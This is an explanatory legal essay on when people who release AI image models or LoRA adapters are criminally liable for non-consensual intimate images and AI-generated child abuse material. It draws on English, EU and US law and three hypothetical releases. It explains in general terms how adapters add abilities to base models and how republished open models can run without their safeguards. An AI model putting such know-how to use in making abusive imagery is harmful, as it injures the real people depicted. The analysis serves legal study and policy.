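# Criminal liability for distributing AI models and adapters built for abuse

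## What is released, and by whom

Criminal liability for distributing AI models concerns when someone commits a crime by publishing a model, or an add-on file for one, that other people then use for crimes. The question comes up mostly over sexual images. For example, someone downloads a free image model, loads a small file that a stranger posted online, and produces a fake nude of a classmate. This is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a real or fake nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. If it shows a child, it is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM) wherever the law treats AI-generated images as such. The person who made the picture has often committed an offence, but it is harder to determine whether the stranger who posted the file has.

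Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argued in *It Takes a Forum* that laws on fake intimate images arose from high-profile incidents and overlooked the tools and their suppliers. This has begun to change. In 2026, the UK created offences aimed at image generators, and an EU ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent began to apply on 2 December. Older laws on helping criminals, on articles for fraud and on hacking tools may also apply to some suppliers.

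Nobody has a reliable total for the harm, but a few counts give an idea of its size. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Part of any such rise may come from changes in searching and reporting. The IWF notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its video totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them.

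*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on a single anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. It estimated that 55.8 per cent of them showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. The real increase is probably smaller, because at least one site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets, and the software that sorted celebrities from everyone else was right on 88 of 100 test images. Even so, ordinary people seem to make up about half of the targets on that forum.

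### Models, adapters and open weights

An AI image model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn a user's words or picture into a new picture. The developer trains the model by running it on a very large set of examples and adjusting the weights until the output resembles the examples. A base model is a general model from which others make specialised versions.

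*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed models from open ones. A closed model stays under the control of its developer, who can refuse a user's request or block the resulting image. When a developer releases an open model, it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The difference matters most for safeguards, which are the training, filters and other measures meant to stop a model from producing harmful output, because users who download a model decide whether to run its filters.

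Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on chosen data to make it better at a particular task. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model on pictures of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The same process works for harmful subjects. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a base model can look safe when its developer publishes it and still acquire harmful abilities when a user fine-tunes it. A developer's own safety tests are therefore weak evidence of what later versions will do.

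A fine-tuned model can be as large as the original. An adapter is a much smaller file of extra weights that changes what a base model produces. The usual kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models, and users of image models later adopted it.

If one block of the base model's weights, *W*, is a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. The adapter leaves *W* unchanged and supplies two thin grids, *B* with 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* with 16 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a grid of corrections the same size as *W*, and the software runs the model on *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. Together, *B* and *A* hold 32,000 numbers, about 3 per cent of the million. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 image adapters and found that the most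 common width, the number of columns in *B*, was 16. A whole adapter may be only a few megabytes.

An adapter's corrections cannot produce an image without *W*, and the adapter file contains no photograph that anyone could open and view. Once a user loads it into the right base model, it may supply exactly what that model lacked. Cui and colleagues note that a popular family of open models will produce sexual images from plain prompts but is worse at depicting a particular named person, and that an adapter for that person easily fixes this. Making the abusive image therefore requires both files, and the people who published them may never have heard of each other.

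Most of this technology has nothing to do with abuse. Africa and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe adapters as cheap, easy to host and useful for many legitimate creative purposes. An artist can use one to keep a drawing style consistent across a book. However, an adapter's purpose is not always visible from outside. In Africa and colleagues' sample, 21 per cent of the files contained a detailed training record, including information about the images and captions. Another 45 per cent recorded little more than the base model, the number of training steps and one trigger word, which a user types to call up what the adapter has learned. The uploader writes the public description and can put anything in it.

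### From the developer to the end user

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) traces how intimate images of adults are produced, from the training data through the model and the user-facing software to the sites where people distribute and view them. For criminal law, it helps to trace the people involved at each stage.

A base-model developer, typically a company, publishes open weights. A fine-tuner uses them to train a specialised model or an adapter. A releaser makes that file available to others, usually through a host, a site that stores models and lists them for download. Some end users run the file on their own computers. Others go to an app operator, who runs a model behind a web page or chat bot so that customers only have to upload a picture. Many of these apps are nudification tools, which turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a fake nude or sexual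 one. Ding and Suresh report nearly 200 such programs built on open-source models.

One person can hold several of these positions, and the fine-tuner is often, but not always, the releaser too. In May 2025 a large host announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people, according to an update to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), a press release by Hawkins and colleagues. In July the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models to another host. Someone who re-uploads files in bulk releases models they did not train, and may know no more about each file than its title. Copying also makes release hard to undo. In one archive that Cui and colleagues examined, 63 per cent of the sexual models had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available.

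Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 models of identifiable people on one host, uploaded by 2,804 accounts. Almost half of those accounts had posted a single model, and one had posted 975. Prosecuting the few most prolific uploaders could in principle have a large effect, but a law aimed at them would also cover well over a thousand who posted only one model.

The releaser usually never meets the end user or sees the images they make. This conclusion rests more on how the files work than on any survey. The host can count downloads, but the model then runs on a private machine and sends no information back. Hawkins and colleagues say that hosts therefore cannot supply statistics on how many intimate images people make with these files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes linking AI-generated content to its creator as challenging, especially when the creator used an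 open-weight model.

Some releasers deal directly with the people who use their tools, which brings them closer to the crime. On one host, users could offer payment for things they wanted made, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these offers asked for adapters, which buyers could reuse and pass on, rather than just a picture. A releaser who fills such an order has read the request and is supplying a particular customer. Contact is closer still on forums. Medeiros and colleagues separate tool providers, who build or distribute the means of making images, from knowledge providers, who write guides and help newcomers solve problems. They linked knowledge providers to 56.3 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. Somebody who posts an adapter and then helps a stranger use it is in a different legal position from somebody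 who only posts it.

### Three hypothetical releases

The discussion below uses three hypothetical cases throughout. In each, the releaser posts a file on a public host for free, makes no abusive images, and has no contact with anyone who downloads the file.

**Release A** is an adapter. The releaser trained it on photographs of one named woman and tagged it with sexual terms.

**Release B** is a model that the releaser fine-tuned to undress people in photographs. It works on a picture of anyone.

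**Release C** is a general-purpose model that a company published with safeguards and the releaser republished without them. People use it for many lawful purposes, and some use it to make sexual images, commit fraud or hack.

Researchers have found many files like the first two. Cui and colleagues collected links to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual. Of these, 864 were adapters for a specific person, nearly always a famous woman. The rest were tuned to a kind of scene or a kind of person. Famous women dominate because fine-tuning requires a supply of photographs of the person. A model like Release B needs only one photograph, which the end user provides. This probably partly explains why so many of the finished images show people who are not famous.

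The cases differ in how much the releaser can foresee. Release A has an identifiable victim on the day of the upload, and the tags suggest what the releaser expects people to do to her. With Release B, the kind of harm is clear but the victims are unknown, and some users might be adults editing pictures of themselves. With Release C, the releaser cannot foresee who will be harmed, by which crime, or whether a given download will lead to any crime. The line between B and C is also less firm than their descriptions suggest, because a general model may do what a specialized one does. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models that AI Forensics tested for *Unmoderated by Design* undressed the person in a photograph when simply asked to.

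### The criminal-law terms

Most crimes have a conduct element, which is what a person must do, and a fault element, which is the state of mind the offence requires. Walking out of a restaurant with another diner's umbrella is the conduct of theft, but a person who honestly thinks the umbrella is her own lacks the fault element and is not guilty. For some offences the prosecution must prove intention, for others knowledge, and for a few suspicion is enough. The releaser of an adapter might intend that people make sexual images of the woman, know that they will, or suspect that they might.

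Accessory liability makes a person guilty of someone else's crime for helping or encouraging it. A driver who knowingly waits outside a bank while a friend robs it is guilty of robbery too. But the driver's guilt depends on the friend's crime. If the friend abandons the plan, the driver is not an accessory to robbery, although the two may have committed another offence by planning it. For Release A, prosecutors would therefore have to find an end user who made an unlawful image and connect that image to the adapter, and the supply chain tends to destroy the information they would need.

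A preparatory offence avoids the problem because it is complete before the harm it is meant to prevent, whether or not that harm ever occurs. Under English law, a person who buys a plane ticket intending to carry out a terrorist attack at the destination commits such an offence by buying the ticket. An article offence is a preparatory offence of making, supplying or possessing a thing for use in crime. For example, someone who engraves a plate in order to print false banknotes and pass them off as real commits an offence under English law even if no notes are ever printed.

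The releaser resembles the engraver much more closely than the getaway driver. Uploading a file is a finished act of supply, so the prosecution would not need to produce an image, an end user or a victim. But the conduct element then does very little to separate the guilty from everyone else, because an artist who shares an adapter for watercolours has also uploaded a file. Liability therefore depends almost entirely on how the statute defines the forbidden article and what fault it requires. A definition based on what the model does could identify Release B fairly well. It would fit Release A less well, because Release A does nothing until someone loads it into another person's model. A definition wide enough to include Release C would also cover a good deal of ordinary software publishing, unless the fault element were demanding enough to exclude it.

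## Why the law on helping crime rarely reaches a distant supplier

If no legislature had passed an offence aimed at image generators, fraud kits or hacking tools, a prosecutor who wanted to charge the person behind Release A, the adapter trained on photographs of one named woman and tagged with sexual terms, would have to rely on the general law about helping other people commit crimes. In England that law is broad enough that prosecutors have used it against sellers of drug-cutting chemicals and encrypted phones. But those sellers dealt with buyers repeatedly, which gave the jury evidence of what the sellers knew. Someone who posts a free file and never hears of it again leaves much less evidence of what they knew.

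### Accessories in English law

English law calls the person who commits an offence the principal. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) is the leading authority on when an accessory shares the principal's guilt. Jogee stood outside a house shouting encouragement while his friend confronted a man in the hallway and stabbed him to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that his friend might use the knife to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this direction was wrong, because foreseeing that someone may commit a crime is only evidence of an intention to help with it. The court also held that judges had been making the same mistake for about thirty years.

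The prosecution must prove that a principal committed the offence and that the defendant intentionally assisted or encouraged it. The defendant must also have known any existing facts that made the conduct criminal. For Release A, one such fact is that the woman had not consented, which a releaser who took a stranger's photographs from the internet would presumably know.

The prosecution does not have to show that the help changed the outcome, or that the accessory knew exactly which crime would follow. In *Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a country inn knowing that its occupants planned a violent attack. He was guilty even though he did not know they would use a bomb. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), the supplier of cutting equipment was guilty of a bank break-in even though he did not know which bank would be broken into. The court added that suspecting "something illegal" in general would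 not be enough.

The accessory also doesn't have to want the crime to happen. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of a person who supplies a weapon to someone with no lawful purpose in having it. The supplier intends to provide the means to commit a crime, but doesn't care whether the recipient uses the weapon. Release A seems much like this, except that its releaser knows nothing about any particular downloader, while the weapon supplier knows something about the recipient. Some downloaders will never run the file, and some may live where making the image is legal.

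Even so, prosecutors may find it harder to link the adapter to a particular crime than to prove the releaser's intention. A real woman's name beside sexual tags has few innocent explanations, and a jury could infer that the releaser meant to help people make sexual images of her. But *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that an accessory's conduct need not have caused the offence but must actually have assisted or encouraged it. Police may be able to show this if they find an unlawful image alongside the adapter on a suspect's laptop, but usually not if they find the image on a forum, because a different adapter of the same woman or an editing model working from a single photograph could have produced it.

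Help may also be so far removed from the offence "in time, place or circumstances" that it would be unrealistic to treat it as help. The passage of time alone is probably a weak argument for the releaser, since an adapter works as well two years after the upload as on the first day. The releaser has a stronger argument if a stranger has merged the file with others and a third person has used the result.

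### Assisting a crime that may never happen

Until 2008, a person who assisted a crime without encouraging it was not guilty of incitement, and could be an accessory only if the crime took place. Parliament filled this gap with Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. The conduct element is an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence, whether or not anyone goes on to commit it. In a Crown Prosecution Service example, someone who supplies a jemmy believing that the recipient will commit a burglary can be guilty even if the burglary never happens. On the same reasoning, someone who releases a model or adapter could be guilty even if nobody downloads it.

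The Act contains three offences, which differ in what the defendant must have been thinking:

- Section 44 applies to a person who intends to encourage or assist an offence. It is not enough that the help was a foreseeable consequence of what they did.
- Section 45 applies to a person who believes that an offence will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it.
- Section 46 applies to a person who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which.

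Section 45 would fit a releaser who expected downloaders to make unlawful images of the woman. Section 46 would fit one who expected them to make the images, share them or threaten her with them, but did not know which. If the user's offence depends on the woman's lack of consent, prosecutors need only prove that the releaser was reckless about whether she consented.

Section 46 is hard to apply to a distant supplier because it requires a belief that an offence "will" be committed. In *S & H v R* (2011), the defendants were charged under section 46 over a national business that allegedly supplied benzocaine and other cutting agents to drug dealers. The prosecution argued that believing an offence "might" be committed should be enough, but the Court of Appeal did not accept this because it went beyond the words of the Act. A later appeal in the same prosecution, *R v Sadique* (2013), rejected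 other parts of the 2011 court's analysis of section 46, but this point rests on the wording of the Act itself. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the 2013 court approved a single count covering the supply of both class A and class B drugs, so prosecutors do not need a separate charge for each crime the supplier had in mind.

A releaser probably does not believe that any particular downloader will commit an offence, but quite possibly believes that at least one of them will. If 200 people download the adapter and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of making an unlawful image, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. It is unclear whether a court would accept a belief about the group in place of a belief about a person. The Act gives some support for accepting it, since a defendant need only believe that the offence will be committed if certain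 conditions are met, and one such condition might be that an interested person finds the file. However, the jury would have to be sure that the releaser actually held this belief, not just that anyone who did the arithmetic would have reached it.

The closest decided case is probably the Court of Appeal's *R v Jason Russo & Ors* (2025). Three men sold more than 50 encrypted handsets at about £1,500 each, and at least ten of their customers were later convicted of conspiring to supply class A drugs. A jury convicted the sellers of conspiring to commit the section 46 offence. On appeal they argued that a phone could help people agree on a drug deal but could not help them supply the drugs. The court disagreed, because an organiser who never touches the drugs still needs a safe way to arrange the delivery. An adapter that does nothing without a base model is likely to count as assistance for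 a similar reason.

The Court of Appeal also said that section 46 does not require the prosecution to identify the people assisted, which removes an obvious defence for a releaser whose downloaders are anonymous. But their identity is still relevant to what the supplier believed, and the evidence of belief against the phone sellers was much stronger than anything a prosecutor would have on Release A. The handsets cost far more than ordinary phones and had far fewer functions, though they could delete messages and be wiped remotely. The men delivered them by hand, took only cash and kept the business away from the shop. One customer sent Russo a photograph of a large quantity of cocaine. Someone who releases a free adapter on a public host has no customers, takes no cash and receives no messages. A prosecutor would have little evidence beyond the file and its tags, which suggest a purpose,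 as the handsets' odd features suggested a market.

Even if the prosecution proves its case, the releaser has a defence if they prove that it was reasonable to act as they did. Under section 50, the court considers factors such as the seriousness of the expected offence and the purpose the defendant claims to have had. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales and proposed these offences, had in mind people like a driver who changes lanes to let a speeding car pass. The driver knowingly assists an offence, but prosecuting them would make little sense. It is hard to see how the releaser of an adapter like Release A could show that they acted reasonably. A company whose general-purpose model attracts some criminals would have a much better argument, but it would still have to prove the defence at trial.

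The Act is therefore a threat to Release A in principle. It can apply to a releaser abroad who believes that the crime might take place in England or Wales, and the maximum sentence is normally that of the crime assisted. Its complexity may be one reason prosecutors would prefer a different charge. The case note *Encouraging the Continuation of a Pre-Existing Offence Under the Serious Crime Act* repeats the law professor David Ormerod and the barrister Rudy Fortson's description of Part 2 as "convoluted" and "tortuously difficult". In the Justice Select Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007*, the committee's chair complained that ministers had passed off "trenchant criticism" from lawyers as "interest".

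### Devices that buyers misuse

English courts had faced a similar problem with ordinary consumer products. In *Invicta Plastics v Clare* (1976), a company advertised a police radar detector in a motoring magazine. Using the device without a licence was an offence. The court upheld the company's conviction for incitement, which Part 2 later replaced, even though the advertisement addressed thousands of readers and the prosecution had not identified any driver who used the device.

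*CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988) reached the opposite result. Amstrad sold a double cassette deck that could copy tapes at high speed. Its advertising mentioned copying favourite cassettes, with a footnote warning that some copying required permission. Record companies sued, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, found for Amstrad. The recorder had lawful uses, Amstrad had no control over it after the sale, and each buyer decided what to copy. Lord Templeman added that a person who encourages infringement generally becomes a joint infringer only by procuring a particular infringement by a particular individual.

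This was a civil copyright case, so it does not contradict *Invicta*. Criminal incitement could be addressed to the public at large, but joint liability for a civil wrong required a closer link to the person who committed it. Few people would buy a radar detector for a lawful reason, unlike a tape deck, which many would. Release A is closer to the radar detector, and its sexual tags partly serve as an advertisement. A bare upload of the same file under a meaningless name would be a weaker case because it would not encourage anyone to do anything.

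### The American cases

The relationship between the supplier and the criminal matters more in American federal law. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Judge Learned Hand, in the appeal court, thought a seller had to promote the buyer's venture and have some stake in its success, and that merely knowing what the buyer would do with the goods was not enough. The Supreme Court upheld the result on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show that the sellers knew of the distillers' conspiracy.

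Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conspiracy conviction. A mail-order drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any lawful practice could use, offering discounts for large orders and continuing the sales for years. The Court distinguished sugar, which anyone may sell, from morphine, which is dangerous and legally restricted, so that a seller has more reason to notice an abnormal order. Under these cases, the releaser of Release A looks more like a sugar seller, with no agreement with a downloader, no stake in what downloaders do and no repeat customer whose orders might reveal an unlawful purpose. The file's content is more incriminating than sugar, but it cannot substitute for an agreement.

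*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was a civil case about aiding terrorism, but the Supreme Court drew on criminal law to decide it. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three technology companies for letting the group use their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew the group used their platforms but treated it like any other user, and the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously and culpably took part in the attack. The releaser of Release A could not easily claim the same neutrality, because the release is aimed at one woman. But a prosecutor would still have to connect the releaser to a particular wrong.

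The same gap helped to defeat Mexico in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute protects such companies from most lawsuits, and Mexico tried to use an exception by alleging that they had aided and abetted illegal gun sales, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to keep within the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had not identified the particular criminal sales that the manufacturers allegedly assisted. A prosecutor in the case of Release A who could not identify an image and its maker would be in much the same position.

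Congress has not passed a general offence like those in Part 2 of the 2007 Act. Some states have partial equivalents, such as New York's offence of "criminal facilitation", which covers a person who believes they are probably helping someone to commit a crime. But the help must actually have aided a felony, so prosecutors still face the problem of finding the end user.

The most recent supplier case concerns copyright. Cox, an internet provider, received notices linking its subscribers to more than 160,000 alleged infringements, according to Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies said Cox had done too little about them and won a billion-dollar verdict, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. A provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and knowledge alone is not enough, according to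 Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement", which Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* describes as one with no real commercial use beyond piracy.

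If a criminal court applied this test, Release A would probably meet it, because an adapter that joins one woman's likeness to sexual tags seems tailored to making sexual images of her. Release B, the model that undresses anyone, might meet it too, although its releaser would point to adults who edit pictures of themselves. Release C, the general-purpose model, would not. The analogy is loose because *Cox* is a civil decision about a paid service and does not bind criminal courts. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a notice from an association of intellectual property lawyers, reports that their opinion would leave room for other forms of secondary liability. Still, the idea of a "tailored" product is useful here because a court can apply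 it by looking at the product, without knowing who the users are.

### Why legislatures punish the supply itself

An article offence also focuses on the product. Parliament has created such offences for articles used in fraud and for hacking tools. If one covered Release A, the prosecution could prove its case from the file, the account and whatever the releaser had written.

The practical case for supply offences is strong when the harm is hard to trace and hard to undo. Police can act before anyone makes an image, and one uploader may equip hundreds of users whom police would never find. Supply offences are also arguably fairer. The releaser's part is finished once the file is public, and for them it is luck whether a stranger then makes an image and whether police find it. Accessory liability makes guilt depend on that luck. It also gives the releaser the same conviction as the person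 who made the image, whereas a supply offence can describe what the releaser did and carry its own maximum sentence.

The most common objection to holding a releaser liable is that it blames them for someone else's free choice. English courts take this objection seriously. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to an adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the other man had made a free and informed decision to inject. But nobody doubted that Kennedy was guilty of supplying heroin. The user's choice meant that Kennedy had not caused the death, but it did not excuse the supply. A releaser can likewise be responsible for supplying the means to make an image, even though someone else made it.

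This answer does not explain which supplies are wrong. Heroin is a controlled drug and kitchen knives are not, although people use both to do harm. *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, argues that when harm depends on another person's independent decision, the state needs a reason to hold the earlier actor responsible beyond the decision having been predictable. The earlier actor must in some way have endorsed or involved themselves in the later wrong. Release A seems to meet this test, because attaching sexual tags to a real woman's name invites the use that harms her. The publisher of Release C may be able to predict more crimes in total without having endorsed any of them.

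In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that governments have a duty to protect people from harm, but they object to offences that treat a person as dangerous long before any harm and leave no room for a change of mind. In their view, the earlier the law steps in, the stronger the case for requiring proof that the defendant intended the harm. The point about changing one's mind applies better to possession than to publication, because a person can delete an adapter kept on a private computer but cannot reliably take back one they have published. The point about intention applies fully to both. If suspecting misuse were enough for guilt, a cautious publisher who thought hard about misuse could be in more danger of conviction than a careless one who never considered it.

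Douglas Husak, an American philosopher of criminal law, proposes conditions for offences that are complete before any harm occurs. The conduct must create a substantial risk, the ban must reduce that risk, and the defendant must be culpable in relation to the eventual harm. The state must also be willing to punish someone who causes the harm directly. It would be odd, for example, to imprison someone for supplying an adapter in a country where using it to make abusive images is legal. A legislature that has banned only the sharing of such images would have to justify an offence of supplying the tool by the risk that the images will be shared.

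Where making the image is a crime, Release A meets most of these conditions fairly easily. It may not meet the condition that a ban would reduce the risk. Other people copy and re-upload these files, so convicting the original releaser may do little for the woman whose face is already in circulation. The ban would have to work by deterring future uploads, which depends on how many releasers live where police can reach them and how many believe they will be caught.

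## Making and supplying articles for fraud

English law has an offence of supplying a digital tool for other people's crimes, but it is limited to fraud. Under the Fraud Act 2006, someone who builds a fake bank login page and sells it to a stranger is guilty whether or not the stranger uses it. The Act does not apply to Release A, the adapter trained on photographs of one named woman and tagged with sexual terms. But a legislature could copy the offence's structure with few changes, and courts have had nearly twenty years to interpret it.

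### The gap in the older law

Before the 2006 Act, the nearest offence was "going equipped" under section 25 of the Theft Act 1968. It applied to anyone who, while away from home, had an article with them for use in a burglary, theft or "cheat", which meant obtaining property by deception. Fraudsters tend to keep their equipment on a computer at home, where the offence did not apply. Section 25 also covered only having the article, not making or selling it.

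The 2006 Act took cheating out of the older offence and created the offences of possessing an article for use in fraud (section 6) and making or supplying one (section 7). Both apply at home as well as in the street. Section 8 adds that an article includes "any program or data held in electronic form". The Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* give as examples a program that generates credit card numbers, a template for blank utility bills and a list of other people's card details. Like an adapter, the list does nothing by itself, so an offence with the same definition would cover an adapter without any argument over whether a file of weights is a tool.

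### Possession

Section 6 applies to a person who possesses or controls an article "for use in the course of or in connection with any fraud". The maximum sentence is five years. The section does not mention a state of mind, but the courts read "for use" as requiring intention. Otherwise, on a very literal reading, the section might cover anyone who looks after a fraudster's laptop. The courts took the rule from *R v Ellames* (1974), a going-equipped case about items from an armed robbery. The defendant must intend that someone will use the article in a future fraud, but need not have a particular fraud in mind or plan to commit it personally.

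In *R v Sakalouskas* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that possessing an article is an offence under section 6 only if the article is for use in future fraud. Gytis Sakalouskas had opened bank accounts with false identity documents and used the overdrafts to buy large amounts of fuel. Months later, police found a 25-litre fuel can in the boot of his car. The trial judge allowed the jury to convict him under section 6 if he had kept the can because of the earlier frauds. The Court of Appeal quashed that conviction because otherwise an innocent person who knowingly kept something another person had once used for fraud would also be guilty.

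However, the article can be made after the fraud. ICLR's *Regina v Smith (Andrew)* (2020), a law report, describes a landscape gardener whom prosecutors accused of creating a document to hide a fraud he had already committed. The court held that the phrase "in connection with" was wide enough to include such a document.

A person can also possess an article that someone else is holding. In *R v Montague* (2013), a case about false driving licences and bank cards, the trial judge told the jury that a person may possess something in a common pool if they have the right to draw on it. The defence did not object to that part of the direction. By the same reasoning, several members of a private group could possess an adapter in a shared online folder, although prosecutors would still have to prove what each member intended.

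### Making and supplying

Section 7 applies to a person who "makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply" an article. The maximum is ten years, the same as for fraud itself. The prosecution must also prove one of two fault elements:

- the person knows that the article "is designed or adapted" for fraud or for something connected with it; or
- the person intends someone to use it to commit fraud or to help commit it.

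The first depends mainly on the article. The Home Office's example is a device that makes an electricity meter malfunction and so hides how much electricity a household has used. A seller who knows what the device is for is guilty even if they would prefer that nobody used it. The second can apply to an ordinary article. For example, someone who gives a friend an invoice template so that the friend can bill for work never done is guilty.

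Section 7 does not mention payment, and because an offer is enough, the offence can be complete before anyone accepts.

The supplier need not have made the article. According to Crimeline's summary of *Allsopp* (2019), Connor Allsopp, aged 18, obtained a file containing the personal and financial details of 8,000 customers of TalkTalk, a telecoms company. He passed it to an online contact, knowing it was for use in fraud, and got almost worthless data in return. He was sentenced to eight months for the section 7 offence, and the Court of Appeal upheld the length of the sentence. People who re-upload adapters that others trained are in a similar position, but they may know nothing about who downloads the file, while Allsopp knew his contact was involved in fraud.

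### Three suppliers who left the fraud to their customers

Ollie Holman, a university student, made and sold phishing kits, which are copies of an organisation's web page with code that collects whatever the victim types. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025), he supplied 1,052 kits aimed at 69 organisations in 24 countries. He pleaded guilty to two section 7 offences, one offence of encouraging or assisting crime and four money-laundering offences, and was sentenced to seven years in prison. The kits and his messages were strong evidence of what he knew. He advised buyers over Telegram, a messaging service, and kept supporting them after his first arrest in October 2023, until police arrested him again in May 2024.

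Tejay Fletcher ran iSpoof, a subscription website whose software made a fraudster's call appear to come from the victim's bank. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023) reports that its users targeted more than 200,000 people in the UK, whose losses exceeded £43 million. Changing the number a call displays has some honest uses; a doctor might call from a mobile and show the surgery's number. But iSpoof also intercepted the passwords that victims typed on their keypads, and offered subscribers tutorials and technical help.

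Fletcher's sentence of 13 years and four months exceeds the section 7 maximum because it covers several offences. He received seven years and four months for making or supplying the article, a concurrent term of the same length for encouraging or assisting fraud, and a further six years for moving the proceeds. He appealed, and in *R v Steven Cooper & Ors* (2023) the Court of Appeal upheld the total. It explained that he committed the section 7 offence by setting up the website and the encouraging or assisting offence by promoting it and helping people to use it, and that a person could commit one without the other. If the same division applied to adapters, someone who posted Release A and said nothing more could be guilty only of making or supplying an article, while someone who also answered users' questions could be guilty of both offences.

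Zak Coyne helped to create and run LabHost, which rented out phishing pages for a monthly fee. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created 'one-stop shop for phishing' jailed* (2025) quotes the site's description of itself as made "for spammers by spammers", which left little doubt about its purpose. Coyne also gave subscribers technical support. The Metropolitan Police's *Met brings leader of fraud platform to justice* (2025) reports that more than 2,000 criminals used the site and could order custom copies of well-known brands. Prosecutors counted at least a million victims in 91 countries. Coyne pleaded guilty to one offence under section 7, one of encouraging or assisting crime and one of transferring criminal property, and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

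These cases are weaker precedents than their sentences make them seem. All three men pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether they knew the article was designed for fraud. Prosecutors put worldwide losses at about £100 million or more in each case, which looks like a rough estimate. The men had also run profitable businesses and caused enormous losses, so their sentences are a poor guide to what someone should receive for a free upload.

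Even so, Holman would probably have been guilty under section 7 without the profits, the Telegram channel or any customers. If he had posted one kit for free on a public website, he would still have supplied a page that he knew was built to steal bank details. Section 7 does not require most of the evidence missing from Release A.

### Replacing fraud with intimate image abuse

Suppose Parliament replaced "fraud" in section 7 with "intimate image abuse", meaning making or sharing an intimate image of a person without their consent. The change would be necessary because the Act limits fraud to gains and losses of money or other property, and a teenager who makes a fake nude to humiliate a classmate intends neither. The existing section might apply to Release A only in unusual cases, for example if the releaser intended people to sell the images as genuine leaked photographs.

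Under the reworded section, the conduct element would be easy to prove, because the releaser made the adapter by training it and offered to supply it by posting it. For the fault element, the prosecution would rely on the releaser's knowledge of what the file was designed to do, because the releaser chose the photographs and wrote the sexual tags. The prosecution would not have to prove that the releaser believed anyone would commit an offence.

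Consent would be a harder issue, because whether the file is an article for abuse depends on a fact that may appear nowhere in it. A fake bank page is made to deceive and has almost no lawful use outside authorised security tests, whereas Release A would be lawful if the woman had commissioned it, as an adult performer might. The Serious Crime Act 2007 requires only recklessness about consent, but section 7 of the Fraud Act requires knowledge, and a court would probably extend that requirement to the woman's lack of consent. A releaser who had never met her could hardly claim to have thought she agreed. Someone who re-uploaded 500 adapters from an archive might claim this more plausibly, so prosecutors would do best to choose the files whose titles showed their purpose.

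A larger problem is that many adapters of real people have no sexual content. Suppose the releaser had trained the file on ordinary portraits of the woman and tagged it only with her name. A fan could use it to make pictures of her in a spacesuit. Another user could load it into a base model that already produces nudity and make much the same images as with Release A. Such base models tend to lack a particular person's likeness, so the file may supply the most important part of those images.

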